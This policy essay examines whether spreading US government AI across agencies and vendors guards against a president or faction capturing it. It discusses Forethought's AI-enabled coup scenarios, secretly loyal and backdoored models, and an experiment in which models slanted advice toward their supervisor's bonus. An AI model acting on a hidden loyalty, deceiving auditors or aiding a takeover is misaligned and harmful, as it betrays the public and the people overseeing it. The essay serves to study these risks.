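# Fragmented government AI adoption and the risk that one faction captures the state's AI

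## Who buys, runs and commands AI in the American government

Many separate bodies in the United States government choose artificial intelligence (AI) systems, pay for them and decide who may use them. These include civilian agencies, the armed services, intelligence agencies, states and cities. Dispersion means the spread of government AI across bodies with their own budgets, contracts, systems and authority. Consolidation means moving that AI onto shared contracts, platforms, rules or databases. The question is whether dispersion makes it hard for a president, a general or some other small group to take control of the state's AI and use it as a single tool, and whether consolidation is undoing that protection.

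Such a group would want tax and benefit records to find people, police and immigration systems to track them, military systems to plan operations and move troops, and the civil service's everyday office software to keep the government running. Different officials run these systems under different laws, but the group would not need all of them. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions where the plotters could stop other forces from intervening, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Forethought, a research group concerned with advanced AI. The equivalent with AI would be commanding a few powerful systems and having enough access to the rest to stop them from interfering.

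### Capture, coups and overreach

A faction is a small group that acts together to gain power for itself, whether its members are in the White House, a military headquarters or an AI company. Capture is gaining enough control over the state's AI systems to direct them together, outside lawful limits. An official who illegally searches one database to settle a private grudge has not captured the state's AI, because he controls no other systems. A president who has every agency buy the same software does direct the systems together, but may well do so lawfully, in which case that isn't capture either.

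An AI-enabled coup is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group that relies on AI for work or force that once needed many people. Capturing the government's AI is one route, though Forethought also describes a company that secretly builds its own army of drones without using any government system. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate, but leaders could replace them with AI that obeys one person. Developers could also give a model a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. Or a few people could keep the strongest abilities in strategy and hacking for themselves. Forethought was describing AI that surpasses the best human experts in such fields, well beyond what existed when it published in April 2025.

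In a conventional coup, officers or other elites take power by force or the threat of it. Forethought cites more than 200 successful cases between 1950 and 2010. In backsliding, an elected leader works inside the political system to remove the checks on the office, which in extreme cases ends in an executive coup. Spreading AI across agencies affects these two routes to power differently, because a colonel or a company executive starts with no authority over most agencies and has to gain control of each one, while a president starts with legal authority over nearly all of the executive branch. A president can also do a lot before anyone establishes in court that an order was unlawful.

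### Five layers of control

People can steer a government AI system in five ways: through legal authority, contracts and money, the platform, the model, and the data. Suppose a civilian department gives its staff ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's chatbot for organisations, to summarise letters from the public and draft replies.

Legal authority is the right to give orders about the system. The head of the department can tell staff to stop using the chatbot, and the president can tell the head of the department. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues general rules that bind agencies. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21, contains the main ones. It imposes few special duties on a department that uses a chatbot to draft letters. But if caseworkers start to treat the chatbot's summaries as a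 principal basis for granting or refusing benefits, the use becomes "high-impact". The department must then test the system before deployment, assess its effects, monitor it and, where appropriate, offer people a human review. If the department does not comply, OMB requires it to safely discontinue the system. The department's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system by giving written reasons, but cannot delegate that power and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days.

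The second layer is contracts and money. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts and runs shared services for federal agencies. Its price list, *Buy SI*, offers ChatGPT Enterprise at half price until December 2028. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.) The discount applies to tokens, the fragments of text by which vendors bill. The department's contracting officer can end the order or let it lapse. GSA can change the terms on which vendors sell, and *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that it did so in late September 2026, when it issued a long-awaited AI contract clause as a deviation from the standing procurement regulations. Congress can withhold the money. Low prices can also give vendors bargaining power. GSA lists Google's Gemini for Government at 47 cents per agency, but only until February 2027, and a department that has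 built its routines around a nearly free product has less room to bargain when the offer ends.

Staff reach the model through a platform of servers, accounts and permissions. A cloud service needs clearance, or at least a pending application, under FedRAMP, the federal program that vets the security of such services. The department's own security officials must also grant it an authority to operate, and they can shut down the chatbot by withdrawing that authority, without changing the contract. An administrator can also cut off accounts, cap usage or change the standing instructions that shape every answer. GSA advises agencies to rely on authorisations that other agencies have already granted, which saves money but can spread one agency's mistake to others. Some departments instead use an enterprise platform, a single system through which a whole department or government reaches AI models.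 GSA's own, USAi, is open to every federal agency.

The department has little power at the model layer. OpenAI trains the model, updates it and decides what it will refuse to do. Agencies often cannot inspect the code, the model or its training data. When they can't, OMB tells them to test from outside, for instance by sending questions to the service and observing the outputs. Such tests can catch poor summaries, but they are much less effective at detecting a secret loyalty, because a model with one could behave perfectly until it had a chance to act on it.

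Finally, the department's data and privacy officers decide which records the chatbot may read. If they close access, the chatbot still runs but is useless for casework. OMB advises agencies to write contracts that stop vendors from training commercial products on government data without express permission. Will (2026) reports in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* that the National Archives told agencies in 2026 that AI use for "personal convenience" falls outside the rules on keeping records. An investigator who later asks what officials did with the chatbot may therefore find gaps in the records.

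Hardly anyone in this example can redirect the chatbot alone, although almost everyone can stop it. To turn it against the department's clients, a faction would need the contract to continue, the accounts to stay open, the model to comply and the records to keep arriving, and the people in charge of each would have to agree or fail to notice. This is the intuition behind dispersing control as a safeguard, which weakens if one person can give orders to all of those people or if a single platform administrator holds several of their powers.

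### Who holds which authority

Agency heads control most day-to-day decisions about AI. OMB requires each agency to name a chief AI officer, and each large department to convene an AI governance board chaired by a deputy secretary or equivalent, with the AI officer as vice-chair. It also wants officials at the "lowest appropriate level" to judge and accept the risks of particular uses, so officials well below the agency head hold a good deal of practical authority. The Biden administration created the AI officer post, at least 57 agencies had filled it by July 2024, and the Trump administration kept both the post and the boards, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. But the AI officer is an adviser and compliance manager who is selected by the agency head and has no independence from that head under the post.

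OMB sets the rules for agencies' use of AI but does not run their systems. Its memorandum covers every executive department and agency, including independent regulators, so it can change the rules for all civilian AI in government with one document. It also chairs the council of chief AI officers and collects the agencies' compliance plans, waivers and lists of AI uses, so it knows more about that AI than anyone else in government.

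The president's position grew stronger in June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission without the causes that Congress had specified. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected such officials. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* covers the ruling and the separate decision that spared the Federal Reserve. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence* begins its analysis with the Court's reasoning that Article II of the Constitution necessarily entails a hierarchy of executive officers. The decision moved the law closer to unitary executive theory, the view that the Constitution gives the president control over the whole executive branch. The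 heads of most independent regulators, who decide how their agencies use AI, now have reason to fear dismissal if they resist the president.

GSA influences what agencies can easily buy, though it does not command any agency's AI. Its main catalogue, the Multiple Award Schedule, had over $52.5 billion in sales in fiscal 2025. When Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using products from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, GSA publicly backed the order, which affected both the catalogue and USAi. Such decisions can be reversed, and by 25 November 2026 GSA was offering Claude Enterprise at a 40 percent discount.

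Military and intelligence AI follows different rules. OMB's AI rules exclude AI that forms part of a national security system, the legal category for intelligence, military command and similar systems. OMB also exempts intelligence agencies from its safeguards for high-impact AI, and the Defense Department from listing its individual AI uses. The president directs this area through separate instruments. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes one of them, a June 2026 memorandum that pressed national security agencies to adopt AI faster and work more closely with AI companies. The Pentagon has a central Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*), but the armed services keep their own budgets and buying offices, under the authority of the defense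 secretary and the president.

Legal limits on AI are weakest in the military, where a faction would find the most force. Only a departmental directive governs autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon could rescind it at any time, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, while no specific rules cover the military's use of general-purpose AI.

Congress can change that because it controls appropriations and passes defense and intelligence bills every year, to which members can attach conditions on AI. Forethought considers these bills the most practical opening for new rules, but warns that legislators often lack the access and technical capacity to follow what agencies do, especially in classified work. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies, can investigate and report but cannot order a system shut down. They have some independence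 in their own use of AI. For example, GSA's internal AI directive applies to its inspector general only where it does not conflict with that office's policies or mission.

States and cities are outside the president's chain of command. Governors and mayors answer to their own voters, and the constitutional doctrine of anti-commandeering bars the federal government from ordering states to carry out federal programs. But their AI purchasing is less independent, because GSA opens its ChatGPT and Claude deals to state, local, territorial and tribal governments. A state welfare office and a federal department may therefore rent the same model on terms GSA negotiated.

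### Being entitled to command and being able to

Trump's renaming of AI offers a small test of whether officials carry out the orders he has authority to give. In late September 2026 he ordered every executive agency to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in all but statutory documents, and he later called people who kept the old term "the enemy". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that officials had mostly complied. But more than two months after the order, a State Department page still used "AI" four times below its new heading, and half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement had "AI" in their names. This looks more like inertia than defiance. Complying required no sacrifice and anyone could check it by reading a website, so the episode is weak evidence of how officials would treat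 an order to do something illegal. The order had no force outside the federal executive branch, so Trump could not overrule California's governor, Gavin Newsom, when he directed state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

Harder orders meet more resistance. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division, argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) that civil servants owe their autonomy less to formal powers than to the practical impossibility of governing millions of employees. People in government also sometimes refuse orders outright, as several military commanders did during South Korea's constitutional crisis of 2024. Forethought thinks their refusal probably prevented something worse.

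AI may close this gap between authority and ability. Rozenshtein expects presidents to use AI as a "cognitive proxy" that applies their preferences to decisions throughout the executive branch. He thinks present or near-term tools are enough for this, whereas Forethought's coup scenarios involve superhuman systems. How much AI narrows the gap depends on what it does. If a chatbot drafts letters, a caseworker still has to sign them, but a system that decides claims by itself will apply a new instruction to every claim with no caseworker there to object.

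A platform administrator, a developer's engineer or a hacker may be able to change what a system does across an entire department without having the authority to do so. Coup plotters from outside the chain of command would depend on this kind of access. A president who overreaches has ample authority, but the workforce may resist.

### Three positions on dispersion

The first position is that spreading AI across government protects against capture, because a faction would have to win over or break into many separate bodies before it could use their AI together. Forethought's advice is close to this position: it urges governments to buy military AI from several providers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. The second position is that dispersion cannot constrain an executive with legal authority over every agency, who can order them all to use their separate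 systems for the same purpose. The third is that consolidation is worth its risks because shared systems cost less and are easier to secure and inspect. GSA made part of this case when it launched USAi in August 2025, promising agencies faster and safer adoption at no cost to them.

Supporters and opponents of consolidation disagree about whom to fear, because a barrier that stops a general or a vendor may not stop a president. They also disagree about whether agencies that share suppliers and platforms are still separate in any useful sense, and whether officials will still be in a position to refuse orders once AI does more of their work. The case for consolidation also depends on overseers being able to watch one large system better than hundreds of small ones, and on the people who run the large system letting them.

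## The case that spreading AI across government protects against a takeover

The argument for spreading AI across government is that it would keep a takeover difficult. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, clerks, police and tax collectors who can refuse to cooperate. AI could end that dependence by doing their work. But if that AI belongs to many separate bodies, each with its own head, budget and supplier, a plotter would again have to win over or deceive many parties, or break into their systems.

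### Madison's double security

An early version of this idea appears in James Madison's *The Federalist 51*, a newspaper essay of 6 February 1788 defending the proposed US Constitution. Madison argued that outside limits on power had proved inadequate, and that the government should instead be arranged so that its parts would restrain one another. Each part needs a "will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and should not depend on them for their pay. Each part also needs legal means to resist the others, and its officials need personal reasons to do so. Madison wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", so that officials who guard the powers of their office out of self-interest also protect the public.

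Under American federalism, the people divide power between the federal and state governments, and each government then divides its share among departments. Madison called this a "double security".

Madison used "departments" to mean the legislature, the executive and the courts, so applying the essay to the Treasury or the Department of Defense is an analogy. The text gives it some support, since Madison also wanted the lesser offices of government arranged so that each could check the others. But federal agencies do badly on Madison's tests. The president chooses most of their heads and can now dismiss nearly all of them, which gives force to Rozenshtein's worry about a president steering every agency through AI. State governments pass both tests, because their own voters choose their leaders and their own taxes fund most of their spending. Madison's argument therefore applies better to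 protecting a state's AI from Washington than to protecting a federal agency's AI from the White House.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) extends the separation of powers and federalism to AI. It treats some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, and proposes that all four check one another. Madison's mechanism, however, depends on human motives. A clerk may resist an order out of concern for their career, their conscience or their agency's authority, but software that does the clerk's work has none of these motives unless its developers build in a substitute. The ambition Madison relied on has to come from the people who direct the AI. Ten thousand AI agents working for one minister amount to a single will in Madison's sense, so protection against a takeover depends on the number of independent owners.

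### What changes when AI does the work

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions have served people partly because they needed people to run. People influence institutions openly, for instance by voting, but also because states and economies need their labor. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. The paper is concerned with humanity slowly losing influence without anyone plotting it, but the same dependence on people has also hindered coups.

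Inside government, this dependence lets people refuse or delay orders, and Forethought expects AI to weaken both checks. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 podcast interview with one of the coup report's three authors, Davidson adds that a leader dismantling checks on the office has to hold a coalition together. Supporters want a justification they can believe in, which rules out the most brazen moves. A leader who used AI to carry out policies could do without much of this support and justification. Davidson regards the US military as the clearest case. Its members are strongly opposed to breaking the law and expect the same of their colleagues, whereas current law might well allow someone to program military robots simply to obey the commander-in-chief.

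Government is some distance from this. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites an Ernst & Young finding that 64 percent of federal employees use AI daily or several times a week, but those employees are still there and can refuse.

The last step of the argument assumes that it matters whom an AI system works for. So and Imas (2026) tested this in *Loyalty Capture*. They gave eight AI models the same facts about an investment at a fictional company and told each model that it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. The chief executive would earn a $250,000 bonus if short-term income reached a target, and cutting the investment would help reach it. They told every model to be objective. When income was about to fall short, models reporting to the chief executive raised their recommended cuts by 8.1 percentage points, compared with 4.3 points for models reporting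 to the auditor. A follow-up kept the chief executive as supervisor and changed who would receive the bonus. The increase was 12.2 points when the money went to the supervisor and 4.2 points when it went to a colleague.

These effects are modest. The gap between chief executive and auditor had only borderline statistical significance, and three of the eight models, most of them now old, showed no significant response to the chief executive's bonus. Still, the experiment gives some reason to think that copies of one model would lean different ways under different owners, as the argument requires. The same tendency is a risk within any single office, since an AI adviser to a plotting general may lean towards the general even if nobody has tampered with it.

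### Forethought's three risk factors

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this reasoning to coups in the most detail in their April 2025 report for Forethought. They identify three risk factors, and spreading AI across government addresses each in a different way.

An AI workforce could have a singular loyalty, meaning that it openly obeys one leader. In one of the report's scenarios, this begins without a plot, when a military under foreign threat rushes to replace soldiers with robots. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict, so some of the robots would carry out illegal orders. Dividing command is the remedy for this kind of loyalty.

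AI could also have a secret loyalty, and buying from several suppliers is the main protection that dispersion offers against that.

The remaining factor is exclusive access. Only a few organisations can afford to develop the most advanced AI, and Forethought expects their number to shrink as costs rise. Within those organisations, fewer employees could have access to the best models as AI takes over the research and they no longer need them for their work. A handful of executives or officials might then have far better help with strategy, hacking and weapons design than anyone who wanted to stop them. Giving more people and institutions these abilities reduces that advantage.

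The factors also reinforce one another. A company head with openly loyal AI researchers could order them to build secret loyalties into the next model. A president with exclusive access to the best strategic advice could ask which military systems would support a coup.

Forethought recommends buying AI for critical systems from several independent providers. For autonomous weapons, its appendix adds a standard called "balance of production", under which no provider should supply enough systems to carry out a coup, even if it had subverted all of them. The AI must come from several developers, as well as the weapons from several manufacturers, because if five drone makers all use one developer's AI to design and pilot their drones, that developer could subvert all the drones.

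Forethought concedes that a determined leader could cancel such rules, but argues that many would-be usurpers are opportunists. They would seize power if they found themselves holding the means, but would not spend years assembling them. This is probably the best practical argument for dispersion. Dispersion is useful if it keeps officials from drifting into a position where they could seize power with a single order, even if it would not stop the most patient plotter.

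### Secret loyalty and the use of several suppliers

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a model's loyalty as secret if nobody has disclosed it to the operators, auditors or users. The model might be loyal to a foreign state, a company executive or an official. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a policy group, suggests that a secretly loyal model used for intelligence work could, for example, overlook evidence against the person it favors.

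Banerjee and Aarne distinguish a sophisticated secret loyalty from two cruder kinds of tampering. An ideological bias slants a model's answers generally, so ordinary testing finds it fairly easily. A backdoor makes the model misbehave when it encounters a particular trigger, such as a phrase. A sophisticated secret loyalty needs no trigger, because the model looks for chances to help its principal. In 2026, they judged that models still lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme in this way, but might gain them soon.

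Simpler versions of secretly loyal AI already exist. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues' summary of their work, reports that two researchers trained models to favor a chosen actor under specific conditions, and that auditors who could only question the models failed to tell them from normal ones. It also notes that in July 2025 Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was found to consult Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI said it had not intended this. The case shows that a model in public use gave one person's views special weight without users being told, though it is not evidence of a plot.

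Using several suppliers helps partly by limiting how much of the government any one of them could subvert. It also lets agencies check one model against another. Banerjee (2026) points out in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* that a secret loyalty exists only where someone has installed it, and one person is unlikely to have infiltrated every leading developer. An agency that suspected one model could therefore give the same problem to Claude, Gemini and GPT and compare the answers. Such comparisons would work less well against misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers never intended, because every developer faces the same technical difficulty and all of them may fail together.

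Banerjee thinks the comparison could fail if a single actor compromised all the developers, or if one developer pulled so far ahead that no other model could check its work. Banerjee thinks the second is more likely than not. A more ordinary problem is that buying from three companies does not by itself make anyone compare their models. If a department gives Claude to its lawyers and Gemini to its analysts, neither model checks the other's work. Kwon and colleagues advise governments to spread their purchases and to get their testing tools from a different source than the systems being tested.

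Having several suppliers also does little to help if the same buyer can pressure all of them. FAI observes that the official bodies now able to test models for secret loyalties are all in the executive branch. They have good reason to look for a loyalty to China or to a company's founder, but much less reason to look for one that favors their own superiors. Companies that depend on the government for contracts, chip export licenses and security approvals might also try to give it what it wants without being asked. FAI therefore wants Congress to create an evaluator independent of the executive, perhaps in the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress.

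### All five systems or any one

The protection gained by spreading AI across government depends heavily on how many systems a plot needs. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that a government has five AI systems, that a faction has a 30 percent chance of capturing each one, and that success or failure with one doesn't affect its chances with the others.

If the plot needs all five systems, the faction's probability of success is 0.3⁵, or 0.24 percent. If any one system is enough, the plot fails only when all five attempts fail. The probability of that is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, so the faction succeeds about 83 percent of the time.

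| Systems the plot needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| All five | 0.24% |
| Any four | 3.1% |
| Any three | 16% |
| Any two | 47% |
| Any one | 83% |

If the government had instead merged everything into one system, the faction would also have a 30 percent chance of capturing it. Compared with that, splitting the system into five makes the government much safer if a plot needs all five, and safer by a smaller margin if it needs three. The split raises the risk if two are enough, and nearly triples it if one is enough. Dispersion therefore protects the government only when a plot needs many systems, and each additional system adds risk when a plot needs just one.

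Both ends of the table rest on assumptions that real governments may not meet. The 0.24 percent could rise towards 30 percent if one fault or hidden defect affected several systems at once, which is known as a common-cause failure. The 83 percent assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the plotters. If the first failure exposed them, they would get only one try, and their chance would fall back to 30 percent. So when plotters need to capture only one system, dispersion does less harm if agencies promptly tell each other about attempted break-ins and suspicious approaches to staff.

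### Systems that might be enough alone

Critics can therefore accept the arithmetic but deny that coups belong at the top of the table, because one armed service or one cyber unit might be enough. In the AXRP interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why a minority can win. Soldiers don't want to fight their own colleagues, so they try to end up on the winning side. Plotters who control a tenth of the army can seize the main buildings and the radio station and announce that the generals are with them. The other units may dislike this, but if each believes that the rest have accepted it, none of them resists.

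AI could further reduce the share of the military that a plotter needs. Davidson says that if a tenth of military AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter, and the other 90 percent defaulted to inaction in a chaotic constitutional crisis, the tenth would be enough. This is a problem for the advice on procurement, because five suppliers with equal shares would each provide 20 percent of the force, twice what Davidson's plotter needs. Whether five is a safe number depends on how the other four suppliers' systems respond when the fifth's turn on the government, since one subverted supplier can be enough for a takeover if the others' systems do nothing.

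Four kinds of system are plausibly sufficient alone, or nearly so:

- A fully autonomous armed force, if it is large enough to take the capital and its commander can use it without human soldiers.
- An offensive cyber unit whose abilities far exceed everyone else's defenses. It could disable some military systems and take over others, which would turn one capture into many.
- An advice or communications system that most of the armed forces rely on. In one Forethought scenario the military has several AI advisers, but most personnel use the best one. Plotters hack it and have it tell everyone at once that the coup already has broad support.
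- The AI that a leading developer uses to build its next models, because a secret loyalty there could spread to whatever the developer later sells to the military.

Controlling a benefits chatbot, a tax database or one city's police cameras would not give anyone the force to take power, though it could help a new regime find its opponents and keep services running. In April 2025, Forethought judged that military AI was neither autonomous enough nor widespread enough for hacking it to produce a coup. FAI notes that current US policy requires a human in the loop when the military uses AI to select and strike targets. The items on the list are mostly warnings about what a government might build.

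Supporters of dispersion can reply by dividing those systems internally. Madison took the same approach to the legislature, the strongest branch, which the Constitution split into two chambers. A government that followed this principle today would start with its autonomous weapons and cyber units and worry less about its chatbots. Forethought suggests having senior officers command large autonomous forces only through human subordinates, each in charge of a small group, or requiring several people to approve large operations, possibly with a court able to veto unlawful orders. In the example, if a drone force needed the consent of three officers, each with an independent 30 percent chance of joining the plot, the faction would capture it 2.7 percent of the time.

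Such rules slow an armed force down, and a government at war may drop them. They also don't solve the problem of the passive 90 percent. Forethought proposes a remote off-switch for autonomous weapons that does not depend on the AI's judgment, so humans could stop a subverted fleet. But whoever controlled the switches for the loyal systems could cause the inaction Davidson describes, so the switches would need separate owners too.

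### Rival factions with tools of their own

Another objection is that spreading powerful AI more widely gives more people the means to attempt a takeover. The president's office, an ambitious general and a company with a military contract might each end up with a usable weapon, whereas a consolidated government would have only one to watch. On this view, the 83 percent is the chance that someone captures at least one of the systems.

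A faction that captures an AI tool may still be unable to take power, however, if its rivals hold similar ones. Forethought argues that a small group would still struggle to take over a country if everyone had the abilities that help with a coup, because the others could keep it in check. The greater danger is a large and lasting gap in these abilities between one group and the rest. Davidson makes a similar point about elected leaders who dismantle democracy from within. They usually face a long struggle with courts, legislators and opposition parties, and superior AI would help them most if they could deny it to their opponents.

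This reply is convincing for strategic advice, legal analysis and the defense of computer networks, where a second or third user strengthens the checks on the first. It is much weaker for weapons. Rivals with comparable forces may deter each other, or they may fight. Governments run the same risk when they keep several armed forces under separate command, a practice called counterbalancing. Many coups have been short partly because soldiers were reluctant to kill their compatriots, and autonomous weapons might lack that reluctance. Wider access also makes it easier for terrorists and foreign governments to steal the technology.

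Forethought would therefore share each ability to a different degree. It would make strategic advice widely available, to the public where possible and otherwise to legislators of all parties, auditors and company employees. Hacking tools would go first to the people who secure critical systems, and several parties would monitor their use. Access to military abilities would stay limited, and several government bodies would supervise it. For the systems most likely to be enough for a takeover on their own, dispersion means dividing the authority to use and inspect them rather than giving every agency its own system.

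## The case that dispersion cannot bind a president with authority over every agency

Dividing authority over AI among several officials helps only if some of them will refuse an unlawful order, and the president can dismiss most of the executive branch officials who would have to refuse. In his October 2025 lecture, Rozenshtein argued that the real limit on presidents has always been practical rather than constitutional, and that AI removes it. If so, spreading AI across agencies offers little protection against a president with authority over all of them.

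A president cannot follow what some 400 agencies and nearly three million employees are doing. Civil servants can delay an instruction or interpret it narrowly, and they may never learn what the president wants. In 1952 Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders from the Oval Office and find that nothing happened.

### One president's preferences in every office

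Rozenshtein describes five ways in which AI could concentrate power in the White House. Constant AI-driven attacks could justify permanent emergency powers. Automated surveillance could let a president enforce every law against every violator, whereas prosecutors now have to choose their cases. Personalised government messaging could drown out critics. Secrecy could surround military and intelligence systems that even their operators cannot explain. These four expand what a president can do. Only the fifth bears on dispersion, because it gives the president control over how the rest of the executive branch uses its powers.

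Rozenshtein's example, which he calls "TrumpGPT", is a model trained on the president's speeches, executive orders, policy statements and social media posts. Agencies would route their memos, meeting agendas and recommendations through the model, which would compare each one with what the president would probably want. White House staff would regularly show the president a sample of its decisions and use the president's corrections to keep it accurate. Even a diligent president has time for perhaps 30 major issues and delegates the rest, but the model would supply a presidential position on everything. For example, it could check a rule on wetlands permits against the president's energy policy even if the president had never thought about wetlands.

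In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2025 interview by Goldsmith, Rozenshtein described two ways a president could use AI to control the executive branch. In one, officials still make decisions but must clear them with an AI model, which he calls an "oracle". In the other, AI makes the decisions itself. He guesses that rulings on individual cases, such as benefit claims, import fees and immigration applications, make up 99 percent of what the executive branch does by volume. A model that scored asylum applications could be set to reject nearly everyone under one president and accept nearly everyone under the next.

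Goldsmith, a law professor, doubted that a model could learn preferences as unstable as Trump's. Trump said he would not have wanted the second strike on a boat during the US attacks off Venezuela, but Rozenshtein thought he would have approved it if it caused him no trouble. Goldsmith also pointed out that presidents learn from arguments between agencies, and that a sensible president might prefer models trained on trusted experts lower in the government. He was very skeptical that the government was competent to build any such models within five years.

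Rozenshtein conceded a good deal. He agreed that the complete version might take a long time, and said his claim was comparative: the model has to carry out a president's wishes better than a long chain of human subordinates does, which is a low bar. He thought even a president with 10 percent more power would matter. This claim is much smaller than the lecture's and easier to believe. He also became more cautious about his main real example, the use of an AI model by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, to assess federal employees' replies to mass emails. He had presented this as fact in the lecture, but told Goldsmith that he knew of it only from public reporting and wasn't sure how far DOGE had got.

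### Different vendors, the same instruction

Agencies don't have to share a system for this to work, because the screening model needs only the text they produce. One department may draft with Claude and another with Gemini, but both can send their drafts to the same White House model. Alternatively, each can give the model it already has the same statement of presidential priorities. The government could also run an open model such as Meta's Llama, and Rozenshtein notes that the developer cannot stop it from doing so. Buying from several companies helps against secret loyalties but not against instructions given openly through the chain of command.

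Two agencies have already used different AI tools to apply the same presidential policy. The Administration for Children and Families, part of the health department, has deployed two tools to identify grants and job descriptions that conflict with Trump's orders against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), FedScoop reports. The listed vendor for both is Palantir, a data-analysis company. At the National Endowment for the Humanities, DOGE staff gave ChatGPT cursory descriptions of grants and asked whether each project related to DEI, according to SDNY Blog. In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of the endowment's grants, worth over $100 million.

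The screening was crude. Fortune (2026) found in a spreadsheet from the case that ChatGPT had analysed 11 grants for heating and air-conditioning equipment and flagged two as DEI, one for "addressing environmental sustainability". The endowment's acting chairman told a DOGE employee by email that many of the projects due for cancellation were "harmless", but the mass cancellation went ahead. A model evidently doesn't have to represent a president's wishes accurately to help impose a policy on an agency within weeks, which weakens Goldsmith's objections about accuracy and competence. But DOGE officials rather than ChatGPT had the final say, and cancelling a grant takes only a letter, whereas running the tax system this way would be much harder.

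### The legal authority behind the instruction

The Supreme Court has moved a long way towards the unitary executive. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court upheld Woodrow Wilson's dismissal of a postmaster without the Senate consent that a statute required. It held that the Constitution gives the president "general administrative control" of the people who execute the laws. The Court created a large exception in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), after Franklin Roosevelt dismissed a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It ruled that Congress could protect such officials from dismissal because the commission's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". In *Seila Law* (2020), the Court refused to extend that exception to the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

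The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) completed the process. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the FTC does executive work when it issues binding rules, decides cases about violations, and sues in the name of the United States. Officials who do this work exercise the president's power rather than their own, so the president must be able to remove them at will. Justice Gorsuch agreed, but asked whether Congress would have given independent agencies such broad powers to make rules and decide disputes if it had known that presidents would control them.

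The ruling has exceptions and gaps. *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by five votes to four, upheld the protection of Federal Reserve governors, who must receive notice and a hearing before a president can remove them for cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls this the only exception so far for high-level executive officers. *Slaughter* did not decide whether its rule applies to judges on specialised courts such as the Tax Court. Nor did it settle whether presidents can directly dismiss the lesser officers whom agency heads appoint, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), which says the decision may also affect civil servants' job protection. Gillian Metzger, an administrative law professor quoted by the ABA Journal,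 found the majority's language broad enough to threaten civil servants' protection, though other precedents support that protection.

The power to dismiss an official is also different from the power to make that official's decisions. *Presidential Administration After Arthrex* (Rosenblum and Hills, 2026) distinguishes cases where presidents may control the bureaucracy to achieve policy goals from cases where the law may limit them to supervising its administration. A president can supervise benefit decisions by checking that staff make them promptly and consistently. Using a screening model to direct which claimants staff favor goes well beyond supervision.

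Trump had asserted much of this control before the Court ruled. His order of 18 February 2025, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025), requires independent agencies to submit significant regulations to the White House for review. It lets OMB's director adjust how they spend their appropriations to advance the president's priorities, as far as the law allows. Each agency must also appoint a White House liaison. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covers its supervision of banks. One reason to review only significant regulations is that White House staff can read a limited number of drafts, but an AI model could review every memo.

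Another clause makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on all executive branch employees in their official work. An agency lawyer who thinks an instruction is unlawful cannot adopt that view as the government's position if the attorney general disagrees.

### A single model in the Oval Office

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, expects the larger change to come from information moving up to the president. DiNapoli imagines one "Presidential Model" that advises the president directly. Separate AI agents, perhaps one for defense and another for the Treasury, would draw on classified and unclassified data from each part of the government and report to a central hub. Keeping their data apart would stop one agent's errors from spreading to the rest.

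This arrangement would leave each agency's own AI in place. A president who could see what every agency was doing would know where officials were delaying and whom to replace, so the model would reduce the ignorance that Truman joked about. Its main weakness is that it depends on the agencies' data. Having five vendors would hardly hinder it, but it would lack much of the data it needed if agencies kept their records in separate systems and shared them only where a statute allowed.

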